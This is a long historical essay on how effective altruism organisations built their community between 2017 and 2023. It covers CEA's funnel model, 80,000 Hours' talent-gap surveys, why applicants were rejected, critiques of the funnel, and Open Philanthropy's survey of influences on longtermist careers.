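CEA formed its individual outreach team in September 2017 under Kerry Vaughan, and said that the ideas of high variance and of factors that multiply had led directly to the team's creation. In its review of the year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2017) added that people tend to seek out others like themselves, so the next Peter Singer or Nick Bostrom (two philosophers who had shaped EA's thinking) might want a very particular set of peers and never turn up at a local group. The team's job was to find such people and introduce them to one another.

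At EA Global in London that autumn, Tara MacAulay, then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and four colleagues held 15-minute meetings with about a third of the attendees, according to the organisation's *CEA update, November 2017* (2017). The team then took around 30 highly engaged people on a retreat. It would have considered one major change of plan a success, and it saw four. Three people moved from earning to give to direct work, and one changed research direction. CEA acknowledged that some of these changes might have happened anyway, or might turn out to matter less than it hoped. It had also counted them immediately after the retreat, too early to know whether they would last. Still, the result encouraged CEA to plan roughly one retreat or forum a month for 2018. A retreat for people interested in operations work led CEA to hire two people who would otherwise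 have been unlikely to join, and several other attendees found jobs at other EA organisations.

The outreach team also took over EA Grants, which had given £370,000 to 21 projects in 2017 after more than 700 people applied. For the next round, the team planned to give more weight to the applicants than to their specific plans, because most of the plans were speculative and likely to change.

CEA also changed how it measured local groups. At the start of 2017, its main metric was the number of people who pledged to give 10% of their income. By the autumn, it was counting referrals to 80,000 Hours for career coaching. It had made 25 referrals, and 15 of the people referred had received coaching or were about to.

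The choice of audience for EA Global caused more trouble. Midway through a five-month application period, CEA decided to give the London conference more advanced content for existing members. Newer members whom it had previously encouraged to come felt shut out, and CEA listed this among its mistakes of the year. MacAulay thought that restricting the audience, even when done well, helps speakers pitch their talks but denies newcomers the chance to meet the people who know most.

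CEA staff discussed the possible audiences for the 2018 conferences in terms of "contributors" and "participants". They chose people who already understood EA well and wanted to gain skills, meet others or move into new roles. CEA left introductions to EA mainly to the EAGx conferences, which local groups organised.

### Groups that planned by the funnel

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also recommended the funnel to student groups. Its *A model of an EA group* calls the people who drop out "leakage" and advises organisers to accept some of it, because in the time it takes to convince one stranger that EA might be reasonable, an organiser could help a committed member draw up a detailed career plan. It therefore treats getting a few people all the way through as more important than moving everyone on by one stage. CEA suggested that groups count the members who were in, or planned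 to enter, the careers 80,000 Hours recommended most. It warned that organisers who chase a metric can distort it, for example by handing out books to people who don't want them.

*A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19* based a year's plan on the funnel and the three-factor model. Cullen O'Keefe wrote it as president of the EA student group that covered every Harvard school except the undergraduate college. He reasoned that EA lacked talent more than money and that a few people would have most of the impact, so his group should produce "Core EAs". He defined these as people who give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight when they choose a career. The group would ask how each activity would move people further down the funnel. It would rely less on "Introduction to EA" events and giving-pledge campaigns, and more on individual meetings, career planning and social events. EA Oxford also recommended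 individual meetings, and Huw Thomas justified them there by their high fidelity.

Holly Elmore, who commented on a draft, worried that O'Keefe's plan seemed "to make EA into a secret society". She thought EA at Harvard had been strongest when it had many public activities as well as a committed group of organisers. She also thought public work might raise EA's standing among influential people and help the group find future Core EAs. O'Keefe, the group's president, largely agreed that such work was valuable but thought developing Core EAs was worth more. He was cutting back the pledge work but kept some of it, partly because he had become a Core EA himself after starting with pledges for global poverty.

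*Local Community Building Funnel and Activities* (Konrad Seifert and Nora Ammann, 2018) described a simpler arrangement in Geneva, with three circles. The public was anyone interested, members had completed an introductory workshop, and the core would be people who had completed an advanced one. The group had 83 members and was gaining about 20 a quarter, but expected only 10% to 30% of them to become actively involved beyond an occasional meetup. It had not yet held an advanced workshop, so it counted 15 active people as core because it knew they already had the relevant knowledge.

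CEA used "core" for people who had already dedicated their careers to doing good, O'Keefe at Harvard used it for people who firmly intended to do so, and Geneva used it for people with a certain level of knowledge. Under Geneva's definition, a group could report a growing core even if no member had changed jobs.

### Worries about exclusion and elitism

CEA published the three-factor model with some unease. It wrote that "good community building is about inclusion, whereas good prioritization is about exclusion", and that it had to do both. It insisted that people with more resources don't matter more as people, but it feared that members would judge their own worth, and one another's, by how much good they did. It also worried that some might use the model to justify excluding others, and that people CEA didn't help might conclude it had judged them not good enough. It expected to overlook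 some people with great potential. In its advice to student groups, CEA also acknowledged that pushing the most promising people through the funnel conflicts to some extent with building an inclusive and diverse community.

CEA still preferred explicit estimates to intuition. It argued that people judge one another anyway, and that without a model they may rely on how confident someone seems or how similar that person is to them. This is a fair reason to write the criteria down, but some of CEA's criteria also risked favouring people similar to the assessors. CEA was more optimistic about people who shared its view that the long-term future matters most. It recognised that using agreement as the only test would encourage groupthink, so it tried to assess how people reasoned as well as what they concluded.

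Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe wrote in August 2018 that CEA was preparing to expand its work higher up the funnel, with a broader range of events and support for more local groups. CEA confirmed this in November in *CEA is fundraising for 2019* (2018). In 2019 it would keep working with contributors and the core, but it would also look for participants who had begun to engage, perhaps through a temporary pledge or an EAGx conference, and help them take the next steps.

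## Why organisations short of talent turned applicants away, 2018 to 2021

The Centre for Effective Altruism wanted to prepare its most committed members for full-time work, which depended on employers having jobs for them. In 2018 leaders of EA organisations still said they were shorter of talent than of money, and some valued a recent recruit at millions of dollars. Yet these organisations hired slowly and rejected people with excellent records. Over the next three years, effective altruists offered several competing explanations.

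### What the leaders reported

80,000 Hours surveyed leaders in August 2017 and June 2018, mostly at the EA Leaders Forum in Oakland, California. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) had 38 respondents, and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) had 37. About two-thirds of the people approached in 2018 replied, including four from Open Philanthropy, three from 80,000 Hours itself and one from GiveWell. 80,000 Hours tried to reach every organisation with full-time staff that committed effective altruists had founded. This left out charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which could use far more money with few extra staff.

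The 2018 respondents rated their organisations' talent constraint at 2.8 on average and their funding constraint at 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 4. The 2017 scores were similar, at 2.6 and 1.1 (the original report gives 2.5 and 1.2). Many organisations said that neither constraint was severe.

80,000 Hours also asked leaders what a recent hire was worth. In 2018 it asked each leader to think of a typical recent recruit and name the sum they would need that day to be "indifferent about that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for three years. The 2017 question was about the recruit not having been available to hire for a further three years. Between 23 and 27 people answered each question.

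| Sum required | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

The rise in the medians may partly reflect the new wording, because losing a trained colleague is different from having to wait for one. Even so, the 2018 median for a junior hire comes to $150,000 for each year of lost work, and the junior jobs included research assistant, events organiser and web developer. Leaders also seemed to want people soon, since the median respondent was indifferent between their last good hire and two equally able people who would arrive two years later.

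Answers to a different question in 2017 had suggested a smaller gap between how much leaders valued talented applicants and how much they valued money. Eighteen leaders estimated that doubling their funding over three years would let them do 36% more good on average, while doubling their pool of talented applicants would let them do 48% more.

80,000 Hours also asked respondents which kinds of people they needed. In 2018, 20 said their own organisation would need more operations staff over the next five years, 20 said managers and 19 said generalist researchers. For EA as a whole, the most common answer was government and policy experts, chosen by 23 respondents. No respondent said EA as a whole needed more people who were "extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism".

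The leaders also said that the funnel's main bottleneck was moving people from moderate engagement to full-time dedication, followed by helping dedicated people to achieve more. 80,000 Hours agreed and had already shifted its material towards those two stages. Nine people at poverty and animal organisations placed the bottleneck earlier, at getting people interested and persuading them to take first steps such as donating.

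### Twenty applications and no offer

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, written under a pseudonym in early 2019, describes what happened to someone who had followed this advice. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying, but applied for 20 positions in twelve months and received no offer. All the positions were in work on the long-term future, in building the EA movement or in supporting activities such as grantmaking, so the account does not cover global health or animal welfare.

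The hours listed in the post add up to 298, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. More than half went on four applications: 50 hours for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, 40 for an Open Philanthropy grant for researchers in biosecurity, and 32 each for two jobs where the application ended with a work trial. The applicant guessed that including time spent searching for vacancies and looking into visas would roughly double the total. Employers paid for some of the time in four cases. Of the 20 applications, the applicant withdrew three, and two others were speculative approaches to organisations, one of which decided not to hire anyone.

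Other people replied with their own figures:

- One had spent at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018, about 101 of them on specific applications, and had won a place on the same Future of Humanity Institute programme. He or she could afford this thanks to more than $10,000 in savings and parents to move back in with.
- Another had spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests over five months, plus a paid 60-hour trial at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which led to a job there. Employers had paid this applicant about $3,000 in all.
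- A recent graduate of a leading university had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months. The rejections had worsened the graduate's depression and anxiety and led them to stop thinking of themselves as an effective altruist.

People with a striking story are more likely to post it, so these accounts cannot show what the typical applicant went through. But a run of rejections like the first applicant's is unsurprising. One reader pointed out that scientists often apply for 50 or more professorships, and 80,000 Hours later put the share of applications that succeed at under 10%, sometimes well under. If each of the 17 completed applications had a 5% chance and the outcomes were independent, the chance of no offer would be 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. At 10% each, it would be about 17%.

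The applicant had not expected such odds. They explained in a comment that, after going to several conferences and reading most of 80,000 Hours' advice, they had thought EA organisations were badly short of talent and a job would be easy to get. 80,000 Hours had also emailed them about vacancies at EA organisations, but never about one in biosecurity, their other main interest.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts, replied that his team had turned down many applicants with impressive records. He thought that strong talent was plentiful but that "Open Phil's current ability to deploy it is weak".

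### Why a valued hire need not mean more hiring

80,000 Hours had started to address the puzzle in October 2018, before the applicant's post appeared, by pointing out that the leaders had put a price on people they already employed. Those people had passed the tests, learned the job and earned their managers' trust, while a new recruit may turn out badly. Muehlhauser wrote that in most cases Open Philanthropy could not tell which candidates suited the research analyst job until about two months into an in-person trial. An organisation can therefore value its most recent recruit very highly and still reasonably decide not to look for another.

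80,000 Hours also argued that fast hiring harms small teams. Most organisations in the survey had fewer than 30 staff. Each new colleague makes a team harder to coordinate, and one disgruntled recruit can undo the work of several good ones. Y Combinator, an American company that funds and advises start-ups, had told 80,000 Hours itself to hire slowly. An employer that follows this advice has only a few places to fill each year, so it will care a great deal about who fills them and will turn away people it would gladly have hired if it had more places.

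*Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, published by 80,000 Hours in May 2019, used an invented example to show how small differences between candidates could matter. Three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 worth of management time. The last column below shows the same candidates under a manager who needs only $60,000 worth of time for each.

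| Candidate | Yearly output | Net value, $100,000 of management | Net value, $60,000 of management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $150,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

With the more expensive manager, A produces only 36% more than B but is worth five times as much to the organisation, and C is not worth hiring, though C may be capable and have a good degree. With the cheaper manager, all three are worth hiring. So the number of applicants an organisation should reject depends on its managers as well as the applicants.

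80,000 Hours gave two reasons to distrust the dollar figures altogether. An organisation that can raise money whenever it needs to has little use for another donation, so it might demand a huge sum to give up an employee of ordinary value. 80,000 Hours also thought it pretty likely that the estimates were wrong. Most leaders had spent only a couple of minutes on them. Losing a colleague is easier to imagine than all the ways a team would adapt, and a leader may forget that the loss would free some of a manager's time. Leaders may also like to think that their own organisation's work is very valuable.

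It allowed that high values were possible. GiveWell had about 25 staff and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few per cent could create millions of dollars in value over three years. That is plausible for a GiveWell researcher, but it gives much less support to a figure of $450,000 for a typical junior employee across the whole group.

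A commenter on the first reply objected that every hidden burden of hiring was another reason to earn to give, since donors don't take up managers' time. 80,000 Hours answered that a donation spent on new staff brings the same burdens. The commenter replied that an organisation already growing as fast as it could would spend extra money on other things, such as higher pay or grants to others. The commenter seems right on this, because 80,000 Hours had itself said that the limit was how fast a team could grow.

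The person at 80,000 Hours who had written the survey question conceded that its framing was probably a mistake. 80,000 Hours drafted a replacement about the next hire. In it, a genie offers a leader either an applicant who is better than the next-best candidate by as much as the last recruit was, or a sum of money to give to any organisation. Leaders no longer have to account for losing a trained colleague, and those whose own organisations have no use for money can give it to another. In the meantime, 80,000 Hours advised readers not to rely on the old figures when choosing a career.

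### From "talent" to named skills

In November 2018, in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, 80,000 Hours took part of the blame for the confusion its 2015 argument had caused. Its main correction repeated what Todd had told Spartz earlier that year, that fields lack specific skills and not talent in general. For work on AI, it named four kinds of people:

- machine learning researchers who understand AI safety, especially any who could define new lines of research
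- operations staff who could run a nonprofit or academic institute of fewer than 50 people
- researchers who could work out which questions matter in strategy and policy, where the field had no agreed framework
- policy experts with the experience to take influential jobs in government

All except the strategy and policy researchers also had to understand or care about the long-term development of AI.

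According to 80,000 Hours, a talent gap usually exists because the required profile is so narrow that few people fit it, so a gap may be a sign that most people cannot easily help. Many readers had instead taken the term to mean that a talented person would find work easily. 80,000 Hours estimated that employers typically accept 1% to 10% of applicants. Even an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would accept only 3% to 30%.

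80,000 Hours also pointed out that an organisation can be short of both people and money, or of neither if what limits it is management or knowing what to do next. Employers cannot always fix a shortage of people by raising pay. If an organisation has ten equally paid staff and must raise everyone's salary by 10% to attract an eleventh, the new person costs about twice the old salary. Shortages also change quickly. Some jobs that would have been hard to fill two years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell which of the top ones was best.

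It still used the old term, calling an organisation talent-constrained when someone able to take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by doing so than by earning to give. This definition covers only people who could get the job, so it doesn't help someone decide what to do after 20 rejections. 80,000 Hours told everyone to keep a good backup plan.

A commenter on 80,000 Hours' earlier post had suggested a similar division by seniority. In the commenter's view, EA organisations would take almost anyone who could already lead a research group or run operations, because they would need little supervision, but had more good candidates than places for junior jobs. This fits both the survey and the applicant's experience, since each could be right about a different part of the job market. It doesn't explain why there were so few junior places.

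### Too few people to judge

Toon Alfrink argued that EA had too few people who could judge whether a person or project was good. In *EA is vetting-constrained*, which he posted anonymously in March 2019, he took it as given that EA had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people looking for work. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to employ those people, and he knew five of the founders. New organisations could therefore create more jobs, if grantmakers would fund them.

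He saw two possible reasons why they did not. Grantmakers might have examined the projects and found them too weak, or they might have lacked the time to examine them and chosen safer ones. He thought both were happening. One grantmaker had told a new organisation that it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project and was relying more on references. Another new organisation had approached at least four grantmakers. Three of them deferred to another, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and at one point said it did not have the capacity to review the application properly.

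These two cases come from Alfrink, who had a stake in the outcome. He had hidden his name because he was involved with projects that the same grantmakers might fund. But the second case is good evidence of a lack of time, because the grantmaker gave that as its reason.

Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for organisations that support the EA community, reported the opposite problem. Her fund's first open call drew fewer applications than expected, and she had time to examine more. The fund supported about a quarter of the applicants. About half of the applications were clearly not good enough, and when she looked further into the borderline ones, she usually confirmed her first impression. She thought her area needed mentoring and active outreach more than vetting. A year later, she was still receiving only about 12 applications in each round.

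Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought Alfrink was partly right. Open Philanthropy had already made the easy grants, and each of the remaining projects needed more work. An applicant might have a vague idea, no team and little experience, and a grantmaker might have to give advice on all of these as well as assess them. Zabel suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, but could not easily explain why. Another commenter thought the shortage was of senior experts, whom grantmakers have to consult about ambitious or complicated projects. Hiring more grantmakers would help less than expected, because they would all send their questions to the same few people. A sceptic answered that venture capitalists manage without being leading experts in the businesses they back.

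### No structure to put people to work

Jan Kulveit, also writing in March 2019, thought the problem was how EA organised its work. Nick Beckstead, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had said in a podcast interview that EA had no "scalable use" for many people. He contrasted it with Teach for America, which trains graduates to teach in American schools and can give thousands of them a clear role. EA's nearest equivalent was earning to give. Beckstead concluded that EA should focus on making good use of the people it already had.

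Kulveit imagined several hundred effective altruists with similar degrees, good analytical skills and little practical experience. Each works out which job would do the most good, and they all apply to be a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Meanwhile, other organisations cannot fill specialised posts, and much useful work goes undone. He thought EA's habit of looking for the single best option caused part of the crowding. He roughly estimated that candidates for some EA jobs together spent years of work competing for the position.

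He proposed dividing large problems into parts and giving each part to a group, with coordinators linking the groups. Between 5 and 25 regional coordinators could support 200 local groups, which would be too many for a central office to keep up with. A student who wanted career advice could go first to a service that helps people choose thesis topics, then to a coach who knew the student's field. He guessed that such a system could serve about 100 times as many people as one organisation looking for a few with the highest potential. A research institute could likewise pass parts of its agenda to affiliates and volunteers.

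This gives someone without a job a way to start useful work, but no salary. Some of Kulveit's suggestions were volunteer projects that might attract funding later, which better suits people with savings. He recognised that large structures are hard to steer and that few people know how to build them, though he thought the newer members of EA were as capable as those who had built its existing organisations. One reader objected that earning to give already had room for nearly everyone. Kulveit replied that this made little sense for someone like a philosophy postdoc in Prague, who might earn only £1,100 a month.

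### Too few mentors and managers

Someone still has to divide up the work and check the results. In the 2018 survey, one leader had already asked for senior figures to mentor junior people, and managers were among the staff organisations most often said they lacked. Melchin and Zabel had both mentioned mentoring in their replies to Alfrink.

Raymond Arnold's 2019 post on "network constraints" had considered the same shortage in terms of personal contacts. *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) lists it alongside Alfrink's post and Edo Arad's claim that effective altruists avoid too many risks. A reader of the applicant's post made an argument similar to Arnold's, that EA hired and coordinated through a few hundred people who knew one another, and that a social network cannot grow to ten thousand. On this view, EA could help newcomers make contacts, or rely more on credentials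 and open applications. In *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards* (2021), Arnold argued that the community had too few mentors and managers.

A shortage of mentors is harder to fix than a shortage of assessors. Reading an application may take an assessor a few hours, whereas mentoring someone may take an hour or more every week for a year. New mentors are also mostly people who were once mentored themselves, so neglecting junior people now will leave the field with fewer senior people later.

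### How to tell the diagnoses apart

The EA Forum's entry *Constraints on effective altruism* describes an organisation short of talent as one that has money but finds nobody suitable, and an organisation short of money as one that cannot afford the suitable people who approach it. The rejected applicant's story suggests a third kind, which has both money and promising applicants but hires few of them.

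| Diagnosis | What an observer should find | What should increase useful work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few people with a specific skill | Posts stay open although assessors have examined everyone and managers have time to spare | Training or attracting people with that skill |
| Too little vetting | Applications wait unread, and rejected people often do as well elsewhere as those hired | More assessors, or better tests |
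| Too little structure | Capable people and willing supervisors are available, but nobody has defined the work | Dividing a problem into tasks that outsiders can take on |
| Too few mentors and managers | Employers turn away people they know are good because nobody can supervise them | More managers, even with the same applicants and assessors |

The evidence from these years suggests that organisations had different shortages. Melchin's fund had spare time for vetting, so more assessors would have helped it little, but they would have helped the grantmaker that kept postponing its decision. Nobody systematically compared how rejected and accepted applicants later performed, which would have been the best test of Alfrink's view.

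Vetting and management are also hard to separate, because the same senior people often do both. If Open Philanthropy needed two months of in-person work to judge a research analyst, it could not assess more candidates that way without supervising more of them. Hiring another senior researcher would relieve both shortages, so a rise in hiring would not show which had been the limit. A test that took less staff time but predicted performance equally well would help distinguish them. Employers who used it would hire more people if vetting was the limit, but if management was, they would reject as many people as before, only sooner.

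## Objections to the funnel and attempts to measure it, 2019 to 2022

A funnel that ended in jobs at EA organisations would disappoint most of the people who entered it if those organisations could hire only a few of their applicants. David Nash, an organiser at EA London, argued in 2019 that the funnel also left out most of the people EA had influenced. He thought organisers had come to equate engagement with impact, so they designed their events for people who already attended them. Most people who know about EA have jobs, families and other communities. They may know one effective altruist or none, and they look for advice every few years, when they donate or think about changing career.

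### The network outside the core

Nash drew the active community as 10% of the people interested in EA and the wider network as the other 90%, and gave both groups the same average impact. He held these figures loosely, but said the network would still do more good in total if community members had two or three times the average impact. If a community member has r times the average impact of someone in the network, then:

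community's share of total impact = 0.1r ÷ (0.1r + 0.9) = r ÷ (r + 9)

The community's share is 25% when r is 3, 50% when r is 9, and 92% when r is 100. So Nash is right about the total only if r is below 9, and several readers thought r was higher. One noted that 80,000 Hours rated a few of the career changes it had influenced at 100 or even 1,000 times the value of a typical pledge to give 10% of income. Another expected the typical community member to be at least ten times as effective as the typical person in the network.

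Nash replied that a small number of people probably account for most of the impact in both groups, and that the network has more such people because it is larger. It includes senior civil servants, leading academics and people with 20 years in business. Nobody had data on this, and the two sides had different people in mind. Nash meant people who might have read about EA for five years without going to an event, while one critic meant people who had heard of it in a single conversation.

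Even with an accurate estimate of each group's total, an organiser would not know where to spend time. A civil servant who would have done excellent work anyway adds to the network's total even though the organiser made no difference. Nash's meetings in London are more relevant. He reported anecdotally that some of the people he met had 10 to 20 years of experience and little contact with the community, and went on to work for higher-impact organisations or to meet others who could help them.

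Nash proposed treating EA as a way of coordinating people instead of as a funnel. Newcomers would still learn about EA in stages, but then move on to people and organisations in whichever cause or career suited them. Groups would form more often around a profession or cause and less often around a city. They would aim to give each person one to three useful contacts, without drawing everyone into a tight-knit community. EA could also support new causes until they became fields with their own conferences and newsletters.

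One reader objected that cause groups could make it harder for people to change causes. The reader said that two years earlier they would have joined a group for global poverty or climate change, made friends there, and been less likely to move to a cause that now seemed more important. Nash thought it was more likely that people would leave EA immediately because it had nothing to say about the problem they cared about.

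### Careers that do not fit the funnel

Vaidehi Agarwalla and Arjun Khandelwal built on Nash's argument in *The funnel or the individual*. They had two main complaints about the funnel. It defines people by what they contribute to the movement, and it implies that there is one straight path to the centre, which everyone should try to follow. They named three groups that it misses:

- the network that Nash described
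- the "middle", meaning active members who may never reach the end of the funnel but who benefit from the community and may contribute to it in less typical ways
- people who leave, for a time or for good

Agarwalla and Benjamin Skubi had interviewed about 22 effective altruists who were considering or making a career change between July and September 2019, and followed up in February 2020. One of them, whom Agarwalla and Khandelwal call Daniel, found 80,000 Hours in 2013 or 2014 while working for a charity. The idea excited him, but he noticed how quickly the organisation's priorities were changing and did not find its specific advice useful. He researched automation himself and looked for a well-paid job that a machine was unlikely to take. He then trained for three years as a nurse practitioner and planned to give away half his income. His donations would put him near the centre of CEA's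 circles, even though he had too little contact with other effective altruists to be anywhere but near the edge of the community.

Carla, another interviewee, had been much closer to the community. She heard about EA through friends in Berkeley, went to EA Global every year and worked as a technical AI researcher. But research didn't suit her, and she felt guilty because she seemed a perfect fit for a path that EA considered a priority. After some time she got over this and decided to focus on mental health and become a therapist. An organiser using the funnel model would probably count her as leakage, although she may do more good in work she can keep doing.

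Agarwalla and Khandelwal proposed a model based on a person's relationship with EA. Its stages are discovery, learning, exploration, a major change such as a new job or a pledge, and staying for more than five years. They found the stages hard to identify because each person's story was so complicated, and Daniel more or less skipped exploration. The interviews show that careers like his exist, but not how common they are. They also provide little information about people who leave, since the interviewees still considered themselves effective altruists.

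The two conceded that the funnel works well for an organisation that is hiring, for a group that wants more active members, and for people whose paths are similar. Their own model is harder to track and does not account for how much more some people contribute than others, so it would not help an organiser with time for only five people choose which five to help.

### Counting the highly engaged

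CEA chose to focus on students. In *CEA's plans for 2021* (2020), it said that young people seemed the most likely to get deeply involved, probably because they have more free time, more flexible plans and more openness to new ideas. They were also easy to reach, and CEA had a good record with them. It planned to concentrate on highly ranked universities, where it expected to find many future influential people. It accepted that students take a long time to have an impact and may lose interest in EA first. It did not plan to try to reach mid-career professionals, who included many of the people Nash had in mind.

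In *CEA grew a lot in the past year* (November 2021), CEA argued that humanity would have a better chance of surviving the century if there were many more "highly-engaged EAs", meaning people who care impartially about others, think very carefully about how to help, and take significant action. The number of such people produced per full-time staff member became CEA's metric for the whole organisation.

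Counts of highly engaged members depended on who judged engagement. In its review of 2020, CEA reported that the group at Brown University had gone from no highly engaged members to 37 within a year of receiving a grant, but Brown's own organiser had identified them. Giving What We Can's *Community building for effective altruism* gives a figure of 2,315 highly engaged people in 2019, out of 7,400 in the community, based on how people described themselves. Group leaders also told CEA that 892 people had spent 30 to 100 hours on EA content through group activities in 2020, and that 341 had spent more than 100. However, a student could spend 100 hours in discussion groups without changing her career plans.

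CEA came closer to measuring results when it surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of its larger grants in 2019. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA, and graded how much difference the group had probably made to each:

| CEA's judgement | Members | Share of the 145 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong effect | 3 | 2% |
| Moderate effect | 19 | 13% |
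| Weak effect | 64 | 44% |
| No significant action | 59 | 41% |

A "weak" case could still involve a real change. One such member had pledged to donate and had chosen a job on EA principles that they probably would not have considered without the group. But fewer people answered than CEA had expected, and members the group had influenced may have been more willing to reply.

In its first attempt to trace highly engaged people to its own programmes, CEA found eleven. According to *CEA update, Q4 2020*, six had come through introductory courses, three through CEA's grants to groups and two through a student conference with 759 registered students. These are minimum figures because the search had only just begun. Meanwhile, spending on students continued to grow. For the 2021–22 academic year, 13 of the 17 university groups that CEA focused on had funding for an organiser, up from six the year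 before. In November 2021, CEA was still assessing how far the growth in engagement had led more people to act, though it expected the two to be strongly connected.

*Bad omens in current community building* criticised the metric using a familiar objection to the talent-gap argument, that EA lacks only certain kinds of talent. Five more committed philosophy students would raise the count without filling a vacancy for an experienced engineer. CEA had deliberately avoided such distinctions because it did not think it was well placed to rank people or careers. It would count anyone who took significant action based on a good understanding of the ideas.

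### Open Philanthropy's survey

Open Philanthropy was more willing to rank people. Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future. Most of these people were working, or planned to work, on risks from advanced AI, on biosecurity, or on building EA and related communities. Rose and Zabel's advisers recommended people whose careers they expected to be unusually valuable and whom they had come to rate more highly since mid-2017. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. Each was paid $200 for completing a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Open Philanthropy then gave each respondent a confidential weight for the estimated value of their career, and stressed that these weights were guesses.

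Respondents had first heard of EA or related ideas at a median age of 20. When asked what the best age would have been, they gave answers averaging about 16, often because hearing earlier would have led them to choose a different degree. Rose recognised that people may misremember how receptive they were as teenagers, but still thought the answers made high school outreach look more promising.

The survey asked how much each of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups had helped or hindered the respondent. "Slightly helped" earned one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, with the same numbers subtracted for harm. University groups earned 64% of the points that went to local groups of all kinds, or 76% after weighting. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone earned 44%, or 53% after weighting. Those four were older than some of the other groups, and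 a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they praised.

The results also changed with the question format. Local groups came first or tied with 80,000 Hours on the weighted measures when respondents named the influences themselves, but came fourth or seventh when respondents chose from the list. Rose checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about 20% had contradicted themselves between the two parts.

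The best-scoring influences earned about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none earned more than 10% of the total. Rose says in *Introduction & Takeaways* that he and Zabel would have found it plausible for a few community-building efforts to have had over 100 times the impact of the others. The result is relevant to CEA's belief that a few people matter vastly more than the rest, but it concerns programmes, and people could still differ by more.

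### Asking only the people who stayed

Rose acknowledged that the survey mainly collected success stories. It did not count the students whom the same groups reached without success, so it cannot show whether students were the best people to recruit. The fictitious figures below illustrate the problem.

| | Students | Mid-career professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People approached | 1,000 | 50 |
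| Later in valuable careers | 40 | 10 |
| Share of a survey of successes | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate | 4% | 20% |

Professionals were five times as likely as students to succeed, but a survey of the 50 successes would find only that four in five had joined as students. Students would still be the better choice if reaching a professional cost more than five times as much and both did equally valuable work. To compare the two groups, a recruiter would need to know how many people were approached in each, what it cost to approach them and how valuable their later work was. The survey would show at most the value of the work.

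EA groups had mostly approached students and young professionals, so many of the successes would have been students even if older people were just as promising. Giving What We Can points out that 82% of effective altruists were under 35 and suggests that younger people may be more open to new ideas, but the figure also reflects whom the groups had tried to recruit.

Counting the people who leave can also change the verdict on a programme. Suppose a retreat persuades ten people to change career and puts off thirty others who would have done so later. A survey of those who stayed would find ten grateful participants and miss the other thirty people. Rose expected the survey to reveal little about what drives people away, though it could pick up complaints from those who were only partly put off.

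The choice of respondents also affected the answers. In the open *EA Survey 2020* by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 32.1% named GiveWell among the largest influences on their ability to do good, third behind personal contacts and the 80,000 Hours website. GiveWell was not among the top influences in Open Philanthropy's survey, unsurprisingly, since Open Philanthropy had invited people for their longtermist work.

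Open Philanthropy's data support a modest case for outreach to students, because university groups had helped a substantial number of people whom this important funder valued. However, most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018, and the data do not justify leaving out older professionals.

### Causes or members?

*Should the EA community be cause-first or member-first?* later described a disagreement common to these disputes. A cause-first organiser wants more people working on the most important problems and judges a group by what those people achieve. Such an organiser might welcome an excellent AI safety researcher who has no interest in EA. A member-first organiser wants more people to understand EA's principles and apply them in their own lives, whatever they work on, and might spend an evening helping a teacher choose a charity.

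The case for putting causes first is that EA exists to help others, and its members are a means to that end. The essay suggests that much of EA's success with neglected problems came from organisers who spread particular ideas to promising people. One commenter feared that a member-first movement would resemble a religious group whose members support one another and share doctrines but accomplish little. EA Israel's experience gives this worry some support. The group leaned towards putting members first, had only recently built a network of people in AI safety, and remained very weak on animal welfare.

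The member-first case begins with the possibility that EA has chosen the wrong causes. If a few researchers set the priorities and everyone else follows, the researchers' mistakes may go unnoticed. One commenter admitted moving from nuclear weapons research to AI strategy and governance partly because other effective altruists kept demanding a justification for not working on AI. People also keep making decisions after their first job, and someone who understands the principles can change direction when the evidence changes. In the 2020 EA Survey, more engaged respondents showed more support for longtermist causes. Further study may have persuaded them, or people who disagreed may have drifted away, in which case an organiser who selects for engagement also selects for agreement.

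Most organisations did some of both. A CEA employee pointed out that its conferences, online courses and forum served members with many interests. CEA's count of highly engaged people was also a compromise, since it included people whatever cause they chose, but only if they understood and acted on EA's ideas. A recruiter who only wanted more AI safety research would have had little use for the count, because it left out capable researchers who had no interest in EA and included committed members who would never do research.

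## From movement-building to AI safety pipelines, 2015 to 2023

By 2015, some recruiters who wanted only more AI safety research had started running their own programmes. EA groups tried to interest students in doing good and then helped them choose a cause, whereas AI safety organisers mostly looked for people who already cared about AI safety but lacked the knowledge, skills or collaborators to work on it. Their first programmes took around 15 people at a time and depended on a handful of researchers. By 2023 a newcomer could take an online course, then an engineering bootcamp, then a research fellowship.

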